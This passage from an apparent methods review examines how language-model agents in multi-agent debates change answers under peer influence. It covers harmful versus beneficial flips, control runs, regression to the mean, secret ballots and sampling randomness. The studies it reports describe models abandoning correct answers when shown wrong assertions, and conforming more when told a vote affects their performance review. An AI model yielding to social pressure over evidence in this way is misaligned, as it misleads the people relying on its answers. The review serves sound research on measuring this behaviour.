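$$IR = \frac{|Q^T_{+} \cap Q^D_{+} \cap Q^R_{+}|}{|Q^R_{+}|}.$$

The independence rate was 19.6 per cent for Qwen2-7B, 57.6 per cent for Qwen2-72B and 56.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B. A question counts towards the rate only if the model keeps its correct answer under both scripts, so the rate cannot exceed 100 minus the larger of the Trust and Doubt figures. For Llama 3.1 405B that maximum is 56.8, so its independence rate almost entirely reflects how it behaved under the Doubt script. The formula also leaves out every question the model got wrong alone, so keeping all those wrong answers would not lower its rate.

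### Opportunity to be corrected

In a free discussion, peers can correct a wrong agent only if one of them has the right answer, which may not happen on difficult questions.

Hao and colleagues tested five copies of GPT-4o on 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. In 3,277 of these pairs the agent was stable, meaning it kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of the stable pairs, the agent adopted one of its peers' bare answers after seeing them. Of these adoptions, 349 were beneficial, 295 were harmful, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

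Of the 1,811 stable agents that were wrong, 891 (49.2 per cent) had no correct peer, and only 205 (11.3 per cent) faced a majority of correct peers. By contrast, every correct agent had at least one wrong peer, because every question in the sample had produced disagreement.

As a result, the same adoptions support different conclusions depending on the denominator.

| What is compared | Harmful | Beneficial |
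|---|---|---|
| Number of adoptions | 295 | 349 |
| Rate among all stable agents that started correct or wrong | 20.1% of 1,466 | 19.3% of 1,811 |
| Rate among stable agents with a peer who could mislead or correct them | 20.1% of 1,466 | 37.9% of 920 |
| The same rates, standardised for peer support | 24.4% | 33.1% |

The second row is more relevant to deciding whether to run discussions, because a group with no correct member does fail to correct itself. But it understates how well a model responds to good advice compared with bad, because half the wrong agents received no good advice.

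In the five-agent log, the agents had seven chances to correct a wrong answer after seeing a peer give the correct one, 12, but made no corrections. Agents 3, 4 and 5 each saw two peers answer 12 before round 1, and agents 2 to 5 could still see agent 1's 12 in round 2. Nobody holds 12 after round 2, so in a third round an agent could return to the correct answer only through its own reasoning.

Hao and colleagues also tested opportunity directly. They took 250 questions on which a stable agent was wrong and set the four peers' answers themselves. The agent reached the right answer 5.6 per cent of the time with no correct peer, 14.0 per cent with one, 61.2 per cent with two and 89.2 per cent with three. The increase of 8.4 percentage points from no correct peer to one isolates opportunity best, because three peers shared the same wrong answer in both conditions and only the fourth changed,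 from another wrong answer to the correct one. Adding more correct peers also breaks up the wrong majority, so the larger increases that follow combine the effect of seeing the right answer with the effect of how many peers give it.

### Standardising for peer support

The third row of the comparison still mixes correctness with peer agreement. Correct agents tend to have more peers that share their answer than wrong agents do, and agents whose peers agree with them change their answers less often. More than half of the correct agents (768 of 1,466) shared their answer with three of their four peers, compared with 29 per cent of the wrong agents that had a correct peer.

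Standardisation removes this difference by computing each rate separately for agents with zero, one, two or three supporters, then averaging the four rates with the same weights for both directions. Hao and colleagues took the weights from the two groups combined.

| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Correct agents misled | Wrong agents corrected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% of 98 | 60.1% of 178 | 11.6% |
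| 1 | 41.6% of 238 | 47.9% of 219 | 19.2% |
| 2 | 22.4% of 362 | 34.0% of 253 | 25.8% |
| 3 | 6.3% of 768 | 18.9% of 270 | 43.5% |

The weighted averages are about 24.4 per cent for harmful adoption and 33.1 per cent for beneficial adoption, a gap of 8.75 points (95 per cent interval 4.27 to 13.44). When the agents saw their peers' reasoning as well as their answers, the gap was 8.33 points.

The column for correct agents shows the same pattern that Wynn and colleagues found, and here every agent had already kept its answer once when asked alone. Unstable answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, although keeping an answer once is a fairly weak test of its stability.

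Standardisation equalises how many peers back the agent, but not whether the other peers agree with each other or how hard the questions are. Two peers who oppose an agent with the same answer probably put different pressure on it than two who give different answers. The 8.75-point gap also depends on the weights, since the gap runs in the other direction for agents with no supporters.

### How a finding changed between two versions

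The first version of this work, from June 2026, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same 960 adoptions. It called strict conformity "predominantly harmful" and reported that 63.6 per cent went from correct to wrong. The October revision drops the claim.

The June version labelled every adoption that ended on a wrong answer as correct-to-wrong, even when the agent was already wrong. In the revised counts, 295 of the 960 adoptions went from correct to wrong and 316 from wrong to wrong. Together these make up 63.6 per cent, the figure the June version reported. Adding the same two categories also reproduces its percentages for all six combinations of model and benchmark. The correct-to-wrong share was actually 30.7 per cent, lower than the 36.4 per cent that went from wrong to correct. The June version had also suggested that harmful influence dominates because correct agents are often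 outnumbered on hard questions.

A table with a separate wrong-to-wrong column would have exposed the mistake. The June version had the right number elsewhere, in its model for predicting harmful conformity, which used 295 cases among 1,466 initially correct agents.

After the correction, only 54.2 per cent of the adoptions that changed whether an agent was right were beneficial, with an interval from 50.5 to 57.9. In the other seven combinations of model and benchmark, beneficial adoptions at least matched harmful ones, but the interval included an even split. With Qwen3-Plus on MMLU-Pro, most adoptions (93 of 169) replaced one wrong answer with another. GPT-4o's results were also less favourable when agents changed their answers only after seeing an argument. Among the 487 agents that kept their answer on their own and when shown only peers' answers, but changed it once they saw peers'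 reasoning, 166 changes were harmful and 146 beneficial.

### Easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) used a more controlled design in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* and reached the conclusion in the title. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters first answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone. Each then saw answers from six scripted peers, who gave no reasons. All six peers gave the correct answer in one condition and the same wrong answer in another. In the mixed condition, used as the baseline, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each chose a different wrong option.

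Unanimous wrong peers raised the harmful rate by 47.3 percentage points over the mixed baseline, from 15.6 to 62.9 per cent. Unanimous correct peers raised the beneficial rate by 18.8 points over the same baseline, from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent.

Much of this contrast comes from the baseline. The mixed peers already favoured the correct answer by three votes to one over any rival, which probably lowered the harmful rate and raised the beneficial rate in that condition. Under unanimous peers, the two rates differ by 11.4 points. The other 17.1 points of the difference between the increases were already present under mixed peers. Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest case. It followed unanimous peers almost every time in both directions, with a harmful rate of 95.5 per cent and a beneficial rate of 98.2 per cent, but the harmful rate had risen by 91.4 points and the beneficial rate by only 42.6. The baseline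 does not explain everything, because the other three models had a higher harmful rate than beneficial rate even under unanimous peers.

Qu and colleagues point to two other reasons for the gap. The questions a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder for it than those it gets right. A bare answer may also be enough to make a correct model change its answer without giving a mistaken one enough evidence to correct its error.

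Their result conflicts with Hao and colleagues' less than it appears. A unanimous group that disagrees with the agent most resembles the row of the standardisation table in which no peer shares the agent's answer. In that row, too, correct agents were misled more often (68.4 per cent) than wrong ones were corrected (60.1 per cent). The row contains so few agents that this gap could be chance, but when the peers' reasoning was visible, the figures were 95.9 and 75.8 per cent. Beneficial adoption is more common than misleading in the rows where the agent has some support, a situation that the unanimous scripts exclude.

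Even the row without support does not compare harmful and beneficial flips on equal terms. When a correct agent stands alone, all its peers are wrong, so adopting any of their answers is harmful. A lone wrong agent may see the correct answer alongside several wrong ones and adopt another wrong answer. The studies also tested different models. BenchForm used unanimous scripts like those of Qu and colleagues, and the beneficial rate was higher for six of the seven models in the table above. On this evidence, whether language models are easier to mislead than to correct depends on the model, how far the peers agree, and what the experimenter treats as the normal rate of change.

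In Qu and colleagues' data, agents that were already wrong also converged on the same mistake. When all peers gave the same wrong answer, agents that had started with a wrong answer switched to it in 56.8 per cent of cases. When all peers gave the correct answer, agents still moved from one wrong answer to another in 19.9 per cent of cases, although no peer had suggested the new answer. A raw count of wrong-to-wrong flips therefore includes many that did not come from copying a peer.

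### Judging an intervention by both rates

Developers often try to reduce conformity by changing the prompt, but a lower harmful rate alone does not show that the change worked. Qu and colleagues added a step asking the model to reconsider its final answer in light of the whole conversation. The harmful rate when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer fell from 63.9 to 41.2 per cent, but the beneficial rate when they unanimously gave the correct answer also fell, from 52.7 to 33.4 per cent. The extra step mostly made models return to their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. Asking models to reason step by step cut the harmful rate further, to 36.5 per cent, but again made them less likely to accept a correction.

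Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on how often agents start out correct and how often their peers are right. The two rates cannot simply go into the accuracy formula together, because they come from different scripts, one with only wrong peers and one with only correct ones. A real discussion contains an unknown mixture of wrong and correct peers.

Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would receive a payoff for a right answer and should maximise that payoff. Harmful flips did not become noticeably rarer, and in many cases they became more common. Hao and colleagues identified agents likely to adopt another agent's answer, using features that do not depend on knowing the correct answer, and prompted those agents to be more independent. This reduced both harmful and beneficial adoption, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

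### Measuring distance from the correct answer

In the treasure-chest example from Du and colleagues, an agent changed its answer from 225 to 560 and then to the correct 595. The transition table records a wrong-to-wrong change followed by a beneficial flip, although the first change reduced the error the most, from 370 to 35.

*Beyond Correctness*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures such partial progress. It uses ConceptARC, a set of puzzles whose answers are coloured grids, so a wrong answer can be nearly right or far off. A model gave an answer and then saw peer answers selected by the experimenters. It was more likely to revise when its own grid was further from the solution. When it revised a wrong grid, the new one tended to be closer to the solution, even if it was still wrong. The model also abandoned correct grids, particularly when the peers' wrong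 grids were nearly correct. A binary score would miss this effect because it counts all wrong peer answers as equally wrong.

In the five-agent log, agent 5 halves its distance from the correct answer, 12, by moving from 18 to 15. But the group's average error rises from 2.4 to 3 because agents 1 and 2 leave the correct answer. It is also debatable whether 15 is closer to being right than 18, since in arithmetic a small error can come from a completely mistaken method and a large one from a misplaced decimal point. Multiple-choice options usually have no distance between them.

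Measuring movement toward the correct answer also requires a comparison with agents working alone. If an agent redraws its answer at random from the same distribution, an unusually bad first answer will tend to be followed by a better one, even if the agent sees no other answers. Redrawing could therefore account for some of the improvement after agents read their peers' answers, just as it accounts for some flips.

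## Control runs that separate peer influence from other causes of change

An agent that reads its peers' answers also gets a second attempt at the question, an instruction that may imply its first answer was wrong, and a longer prompt. Any of these can change its answer. Control runs leave out one or more of them so the experimenter can see how often answers still change.

### From a plain re-ask to a full discussion

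The table lists the usual controls, from asking the agent again to showing it everything its peers wrote. Each row adds something to the row above.

| Condition | What the agent sees besides the question and its earlier answer | What the addition can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Plain re-ask | A request to answer again | A second attempt, with its randomness |
| Reconsideration | A request to reconsider | A hint that the earlier answer was wrong |
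| Neutral text | Text as long as the peers' messages, containing no answer | A longer prompt |
| No-source condition | An asserted answer, attributed to nobody | The answer itself, as evidence or as repeated text |
| Peers' bare answers | The same answer, attributed to other agents | The attribution |
| Peers' answers with reasons | The answers and the reasoning behind them | The arguments, together with their length and style |

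The difference between two neighbouring rows is the net effect of the addition, provided everything else matches: the questions, the closing instruction, the way the prompt displays the earlier answer, and the extraction rule. This difference doesn't identify which agents changed their answers because of the addition, and its size depends on what the prompt already contained. If an unattributed answer alone changes nine replies in ten, naming an expert as its source can add little, even if the model would readily follow an expert.

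Experiments rarely include every condition in the table. Hao and colleagues compared reconsideration, peers' answers alone and peers' answers with reasons, and tested the plain re-ask separately. The no-source condition comes from *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), which did not test peers' reasoning.

### Asking again

The wording of the re-ask can greatly affect how many answers change. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond three times, then showed the model each of its 594 answers and asked again. The model changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when the prompt was "Please answer this question again" and 16.7 per cent when it was "Please reconsider this question". If a study used the first wording for its solo run and the second for its discussion, about eight percentage points of the peer influence it reported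 would come from the instruction.

The three original answers to a question disagreed in 22.4 per cent of pairs, a higher rate than either re-ask produced. Seeing its own earlier answer seems to make a model less likely to change it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, giving it advice from a fictitious second model, and letting it answer again. The model changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when the prompt hid its first answer and in 13.1 per cent when the prompt showed it. When the prompt showed the first answer and blanked out the advice, the model never changed its answer. A solo run therefore has to display the earlier answer exactly as the discussion does. Agents in the protocol of Du and colleagues see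 their whole previous reply, so a control that shows only the final answer would not match.

More pointed wording can lower accuracy substantially. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) followed maths problems with the same short prompt, repeated nine times. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.6 per cent to a low of 26.8 with "Are you sure?" and from 31.5 to 19.1 with "You are wrong". As a control, they repeated 500 questions to Gemini 1.5 Flash without any such prompt, and its accuracy moved by at most 2.8 points. That rules out repetition as the main cause of the decline in accuracy, at least for that model, but many answers could still have changed, with shifts from right to wrong offsetting shifts from wrong to right.

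A sceptical re-ask is a poor measure of a model's general readiness to change its answer, because a model's reaction to doubt does not predict its reaction to a rival answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave eleven recent models 240 short moral stories. After each verdict they added one line of pushback, and they compared the result with an otherwise identical replay without that line. An opinion that asserted the opposite verdict raised the flip rate of gpt-5-mini by 38.1 points, while a mild challenge that asserted nothing raised it by 4.7. For haiku-4.5, the opinion raised the flip rate by 13.1 points and the mild challenge by 21.7. Across ten of the models, rankings by the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated.

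### Longer prompts

Peers' messages can disrupt an agent's reasoning just by filling its prompt. To test for this, *The Cost of Consensus* replaced the peers' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems. Teams of ten copies of Ministral-3-8B answered 48.3 per cent of a set of hard arithmetic problems correctly when the agents revised alone, 31.3 per cent when they read the unrelated reasoning, and 20.7 per cent when they read one another's reasoning. About 17 of the 28 points lost in the debate therefore appeared without any relevant peer content, and without this control they would have looked like the effect of bad advice.

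However, unrelated reasoning can itself affect the answers. The paper acknowledges that it may supply a useful calculation step, and with Qwen2.5-7B the teams that read it did better (63.2 per cent) than those that revised alone (61.0 per cent). The prompts in this control were also shorter than those in the debate, by about 30 per cent for Qwen.

Hu and Qu instead used six reminder lines, beginning with "Please review the question carefully." The lines contain no answer, but the first is an instruction to look again, so any extra flips could come from that instruction or from the length of the text. A cleaner filler would be text of matching length that neither solves a problem nor comments on the agent's answer.

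### An answer that nobody gave

Prompts in conformity experiments normally show the model a particular answer and also say that others gave it. Hu and Qu separated the two. They tested six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. After a model chose an option, they added six lines to the prompt, all asserting the wrong option the model had rated most likely, and the model chose again. They always recorded the option with the highest probability, so sampling could not cause a flip.

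In the no-source condition, each line was "The answer is X", under a heading with no information except that the text had appeared before the model's final answer. Other versions put "Person 1" and so on in front of each line, or introduced a panel of expert professors. The table gives the harmful revision rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Inserted text | Harmful revision (%) |
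|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7 |
| Wrong answer, no source | 66.5 |
| Wrong answer, numbered people | 57.4 |
| Wrong answer, named people speaking conversationally | 66.8 |
| Wrong answer, panel of experts | 79.4 |

Most of the effect that a conventional experiment would have attributed to peers appeared with no peers in the prompt. Numbering the speakers even lowered the rate by nine points. The result held when the six lines used different wordings (65.9 per cent) and when they asserted a randomly chosen wrong option (60.7 per cent). When they asserted an option that did not exist, such as E in a question with options A to D, the rate fell to 15.2 per cent. The effect therefore depends on the lines naming an available option, not just on their looking like answers.

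The effects behind these averages differed between models. Labelling the lines as coming from people lowered the rate in the three Qwen models and Mistral-7B, by as much as 31 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but raised it in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The expert panel added 29.7 points to Llama's no-source rate but only 3.6 to Qwen2.5-7B's, which was already 91.8 per cent.

Harmful revision also includes changes to answers that the lines never asserted. When all six lines stated the correct answer without a source, models that had already chosen it abandoned it 25.7 per cent of the time. Those changes cannot be adoption, so inserting an answer also makes these models change their answers for some more general reason. Adoption probably accounts for most of the 66.5 per cent harmful revision rate, because when a model made a harmful flip, the probability of the asserted option rose by 0.79 on average.

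The size of the effect also depends on the answer format. When the options were hidden and models wrote free answers, two of the models had a no-source rate of 75.4 per cent. That was only 26.5 points above the re-ask, so the two models lost nearly half of their correct answers when the prompt merely told them to double-check. All six models are small by current standards, and in the main test they had to pick an option without writing any reasoning first. Larger models that reason before answering may well react less.

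### Is an unattributed assertion still evidence?

One can object that a message still carries information when its speaker is removed. Someone who finds "The answer is C" printed on an exam paper has some reason to consider C, whoever wrote it. Similarly, it may be reasonable for a model to treat text in its prompt as being there for a purpose, or as coming from the user. On this view, the no-source condition is another form of persuasion, and its high rate of answer changes does not show that the response to peers is an artefact.

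Hu and Qu largely accept this. By "speaker-free" they mean only that the prompt names no person or group, and they suggest that models treat the repeated answer as evidence whose weight depends on its framing. Some of their further tests fit that account. The harmful revision rate was 80.4 per cent when the prompt presented the same wrong answer as a retrieved reference, about the same as with the expert panel, and 67.7 per cent when the answer was attributed to a corrupted log. If a hidden human speaker were responsible, the retrieved reference should have had less effect.

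Other tests are harder to explain as models responding to evidence. Two of the models saw six identical assertions with a short description of where the text came from. The harmful revision rate was 98.9 per cent when the source was described as a retrieved reference, 91.5 per cent when it was a person, and still 52.0 per cent when it was an "unrelated random string". A random string is not evidence, so either the models partly ignored the label, or repeating an answer makes them more likely to choose it regardless of its value as evidence. Adding repetitions also did not have the effect that adding independent evidence should. One unattributed line changed 91.6 per cent of these two models' correct answers, while six lines changed 74.7 per cent. With named speakers, one line changed 51.3 per cent and six changed 62.7 per cent.

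The no-source rate is therefore best used as a baseline for testing whether it matters who gave the answer. The difference between the no-source and peer conditions measures the effect of attribution, which can be negative if "Person 1" makes a statement sound less reliable than it would unattributed. This difference does not capture all of the peers' influence, because in a real discussion the answer is in the prompt only because a peer gave it. The solo run is the relevant baseline for a developer who wants to know whether exchanging answers changes the outcome. The no-source condition matters when the developer wants to explain that change as deference to a group.

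### Three branches from the same first answer

Hao and colleagues designed their experiment, used in earlier sections as evidence on the direction of flips, to separate agents that changed their answers because of peers from agents that would have changed them anyway. They put 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions to five copies of GPT-4o and used the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs.

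Each pair then went through three conditions, all starting from the same recorded answer. In the first, the agent saw only its own earlier answer. In the second, it also saw the other four agents' answers, and in the third, it saw their reasoning as well. All three prompts ended with the same request to reconsider, and none mentioned a majority or how reliable the peers were.

Answers changed in 37.0 per cent of pairs when the agent reconsidered alone, 46.9 per cent after it saw its peers' answers, and 50.6 per cent after it saw their reasoning too. Hao and colleagues then sorted the pairs by how the same agent behaved across the three conditions.

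| Category | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept its answer alone, adopted a peer's on seeing bare answers (strict conformity) | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept its answer in both of those conditions, adopted a peer's on seeing reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Kept its answer in all three conditions | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% |

The strict conformity rate is 960 adoptions divided by the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer when alone, or 29.3 per cent (95 per cent interval 27.5 to 31.2). On GPQA-Diamond, the rate was 29.2 per cent.

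The sample contains only questions that had produced disagreement, so it overrepresents questions on which the model is unsure. This is the right sample for a discussion, since agents that all agree have little to discuss, but the solo run has to use it too. On the GPQA questions with disagreement, 39.2 per cent of answers changed in the solo run. In the wording test, which covered all 198 questions, 16.7 per cent changed when the prompt used the same verb. The two tests differed in other ways, but a solo rate from all questions would probably have been far too low a baseline for a discussion of the disputed ones.

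In round 1 of the five-agent log, agents 2 and 5 change their answers after seeing their peers' answers, a raw flip rate of 40 per cent. Agent 2 also changes its answer when run alone, so the solo rate is 20 per cent. Of the four agents that keep their answers when run alone, only agent 5 adopts a peer's answer, so strict conformity is 1 of 4, or 25 per cent. By round 2, agent 1 has also adopted a peer's answer, which raises the flip rate to 60 per cent and strict conformity to 2 of 4, or 50 per cent.

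### Subtracting the solo rate or conditioning on stability

The simpler way to use a solo run is to subtract its flip rate from the discussion's. For GPT-4o this gives 46.9 minus 37.0, or about 10 points, which looks much smaller than 29.3 per cent. The two figures differ partly because their denominators differ, but mainly because subtraction lets two opposite effects cancel. The published totals are enough to fill in the full table.

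| | Kept after peers' answers | Changed after peers' answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept alone | 2,183 | 1,094 | 3,277 |
| Changed alone | 581 | 1,342 | 1,923 |
| Total | 2,764 | 2,436 | 5,200 |

Pairs that changed in both conditions contribute equally to the two flip rates and drop out of the difference. What remains is

$$\text{flip rate with peers} - \text{flip rate alone} = \frac{1{,}094 - 581}{5{,}200} \approx 9.9 \text{ points}.$$

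In the 1,094 pairs, the agent changed its answer only when it saw its peers' answers, and in 960 of them it switched to an answer that a peer had given. In the 581 pairs, it changed only when it was alone. Some of those changes were due to chance and could have happened in either condition, but peers can also keep an agent from changing its answer, for instance when three of them share it. Subtracting 581 from 1,094 therefore gives an estimate of the changes peers caused minus those they prevented.

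A small change to the five-agent log shows how subtracting the solo flip rate from the discussion flip rate can hide peer influence. Suppose agent 3 had moved from 15 to 18 when asked again alone, but kept 15 in the discussion, where agent 4 also held it. Both flip rates would then be 40 per cent and the difference would be zero, even though agent 5 kept 18 alone and gave it up after seeing its peers' answers.

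Qwen3-Plus behaved like this on a large scale. On the 337 MMLU-Pro questions where its copies disagreed, it changed 74.1 per cent of its answers when reconsidering alone and 47.8 per cent after seeing its peers' answers. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives minus 26 percentage points. This correctly describes the net effect on stability, and Hao and colleagues suggest that seeing peers' answers may have limited how often the model switched. But it is not a valid measure of conformity, because 169 of the roughly 437 pairs that were stable alone (39 per cent) still adopted a peer's answer.

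Conditioning on stability has the opposite weakness, because it gives no information about the agents it excludes. Agents that also changed their answers alone made 55 per cent of GPT-4o's 2,436 changes after seeing peers' answers, though they did not always change to the same answer both times. Agent 2 in the log belongs to this group. It may have found its peers' answers convincing, or it may have spotted what it took for an error on its own, and one run of each kind is not enough to determine which.

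A third option is to compare the share of replies that give one particular answer with and without the participants, instead of the share that changed. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did this in their missing-word test, where they measured how much the share of answers giving the participants' word changed. Random changes occur in both conditions and largely cancel, so the method also works for a model that wavers a great deal alone. Some of the participants' words were close in meaning to a model's favourite, but the model had never written them in 100 open attempts. Ten participants still raised the share of those words by 30 points, so the model was not just choosing among answers it already gave.

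### Drifting back to the usual answer

An agent can switch to the majority answer without being influenced by it, because when the agents are copies of one model, the majority answer is often just the one that the model usually gives. Suppose a model answers 15 in four attempts out of five and 12 in the rest. Five copies will often split four to one. If the agent that said 12 answers again, ignoring the others, it will switch to 15 with 80 per cent probability, and in the log this will look like a lone dissenter giving in to a unanimous majority.

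Researchers who study people have run into the same problem, regression to the mean, in which an unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, repeated a well-known conformity experiment in which participants rate the attractiveness of faces, see a group's rating, and rate the faces again half an hour later. In their version, 13 students never saw the group's ratings. The standard analysis still showed conformity, because the group's rating could be much lower than a student's only when the student's was high, and high ratings tend to fall on a second attempt. The effect disappeared after Yu and Chen controlled for the first rating.

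The original effect may still have been partly real. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, showed the group's ratings to half of their 54 participants and hid them from the rest. Both halves appeared to conform, but those who saw the ratings did so significantly more, and that difference is the real influence.

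Huang and Zhang found a similar pull in language models toward their usual verdict. They replaced a model's usual verdict in the transcript with the opposite one, which the model had also produced on some attempts. Adding a line of opposing opinion then raised the rate of return to the usual verdict by 32.5 to 76.8 points in nine of ten models, and what the line said made little difference. In a discussion, agents in the minority are more likely to hold a verdict their model rarely gives, so almost any message may be enough to make them switch back to the usual one.

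The strict conformity test catches only some of these cases because it checks stability once. An agent with a 40 per cent chance of changing on every attempt passes the check 60 per cent of the time, and then has the same 40 per cent chance of changing in the discussion even if it ignores its peers. Hao and colleagues note that a single check can miss real adoption when an agent's solo answers vary. It can also count changes that peers did not cause as adoption. One of their follow-ups used 145 cases in which GPT-4o had kept an assigned correct answer both alone and after seeing a bare wrong one. In fresh calls, with somewhat different prompts and materials, the model chose the bare wrong answer in 45.5 per cent of the same cases. The 39 per cent conformity rate for Qwen3-Plus calls for particular caution because the model's answers change three times in four.

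A second solo run addresses this, following Yu and Chen. The experimenter treats it as the discussion and measures the share of agents that kept their answer in the first solo run but switched in the second to a peer's answer they had never seen. Chance and drift together produce this rate of "strict conformity", so only the excess over it in the real discussion can be attributed to peers.

### What the reasons add

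Showing GPT-4o its peers' reasoning raised the flip rate by only 3.7 percentage points compared with showing only their answers, again because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In 487 (22 per cent) of the 2,183 pairs where the agent had kept its answer both alone and after seeing only its peers' answers, it adopted a peer's answer once it could see the reasoning.

A peer's reasoning can sway a model through its content or by looking like an argument. To separate the two effects, Hao and colleagues held the question and a wrong answer fixed and varied what a single peer wrote. The model saw a correct answer presented as its own earlier one, then read the peer's message and answered again. The message took one of four forms: the wrong answer alone, or the wrong answer with a claim that it was correct, with generic text (such as a statement that the option fits the overall context of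 the question), or with a plausible but mistaken argument about the question itself. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, as a percentage of 500 cases.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| With generic text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
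| With a specific wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

A specific wrong argument was more persuasive than generic text for all three models, by 9 to 25 points. Generic text had no consistent effect compared with the bare claim of correctness. It made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, as if the empty argument counted against the answer. Length is still a confound, since the generic text added about 130 tokens and the specific argument about 100 more, but length alone would not explain why the two models moved in opposite directions.

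The levels in this table are a poor guide to ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues chose the cases from questions on which reasoning had apparently already misled GPT-4o. GPT-4o had actually given the correct answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 of the others, the wrong answer attributed to the peer was GPT-4o's own. This may partly explain why GPT-4o looks so much more suggestible than the other two models, which saw the same materials. But it does not explain most of the effect. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o saw the assigned correct answer and no peer, and it chose the wrong answer only 8.2 per cent of the time.

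### Open and secret ballots

None of these comparisons isolates normative influence, the pressure to meet others' expectations, because every added message also carries information. Bito and colleagues kept the information fixed and changed the audience. In their vote on which fruit to display, the agent's coworkers state the same preferences whether the ballot is open or secret, so the agent gets the same information about the fruit in both cases.

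GPT-5.1 was one of the two models that the open ballot did not sway, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review, or described the colleagues as permanent members of its team. Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of these changes. It was also the only one of the six models that didn't respond to a test of informational influence, in which the colleagues had inspected the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. A model that is unaffected by its audience may therefore be unaffected by its colleagues altogether.

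The evidence is weaker than one would expect from 120 votes per condition. Bito and colleagues ran five of the six models at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, where repeating a prompt mostly repeats the reply, so the results rest on a few scenarios and wordings. The prompt assigned the model its initial preference, and giving up an assigned preference for one fruit may be easier than giving up an answer the model has worked out. A model could also take the mention of a performance review as a hint that the task is to agree.

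*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) uses cases where an agent's private information and the public information from others cancel exactly, leaving each option with a probability of one half. A model that sides with the group in these cases gives the public information too much weight. Models did this in a legal task with high uncertainty but not in a medical task with less. The paper interprets the legal result as a possible sign of normative influence, but a model that simply overestimates how much others know would do the same. The ballot avoids this ambiguity by varying whether peers see the answer. An experimenter can easily use this method in a debate by showing agents the same peer answers twice, telling them once that the peers will see their new answer and once that they will not.

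## Sampling temperature, repeated runs and error bars

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running it normally draws the next token at random from those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce the answer 12 on one call and 15 on the next, so some of the answer flips in a discussion log come from this randomness alone. If an agent answers independently each time, a short formula gives the expected number of these flips, which is often surprisingly large.

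### How often two draws differ

Suppose a model gives answer $k$ with probability $p_k$, and each call is independent of the last. Two calls both produce answer $k$ with probability $p_k^2$, so they differ with probability

$$F = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

If the model gives three answers with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, $F = 1 - (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46$. Although it gives one answer 70 per cent of the time, it would flip in 46 per cent of before-and-after pairs even with no new input.

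These flips can also look like a tendency to accept corrections. If the 70 per cent answer is the correct one, 21 per cent of pairs go from correct to wrong, 21 per cent from wrong to correct, and 4 per cent from one wrong answer to another. Harmful and beneficial flips are equally common, but the harmful rate is 30 per cent of initially correct answers and the beneficial rate is 70 per cent of initially wrong ones, because fewer answers start out wrong. A model that was right 30 per cent of the time would show the opposite pattern and look easy to mislead.

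The probabilities are usually unknown, but $F$ can be estimated as the share of pairs of repeated calls that disagree. In the 198-question test by Hao and colleagues, three identical calls to GPT-4o disagreed in 22.4 per cent of pairs (95 per cent interval 17.8 to 27.1). Disagreement varied widely between questions. The three calls agreed on 136 questions, split two to one on about 53, and gave three different answers on about nine. Putting the observed share of each answer into the formula would give an estimate one third too low, because this method also compares each call with itself.

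### Why agents flip less than the formula predicts

In the five-agent log, the round-0 answers were 12, 12, 15, 15 and 18. Eight of the ten possible pairs disagree, so if the agents are copies of one model, the estimate of $F$ is 80 per cent. Only one of the five agents changed its answer in the solo run. Five draws give a very rough estimate, but $F$ is commonly higher than the rate of change in solo runs.

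The formula assumes the second draw is unaffected by the first, but an agent in a discussion normally sees its own earlier answer and tends to keep it. Kumaran and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly and found that showing a model its earlier choice raised its confidence in that choice. As a baseline, they used trials that hid both the earlier answer and the advice, since any change there comes from sampling or small differences in the prompt.

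A crude correction is to assume that the agent repeats its earlier answer with probability $s$ and otherwise draws a new one, so that it flips with probability $(1-s)F$. Hao and colleagues' re-ask flip rates were 8.8 per cent with neutral wording and 16.7 per cent with a request to reconsider, compared with 22.4 per cent for independent calls. These rates give $s$ values of about 0.6 and 0.25, which would reduce the 46 per cent in the example to 18 and 34 per cent respectively.

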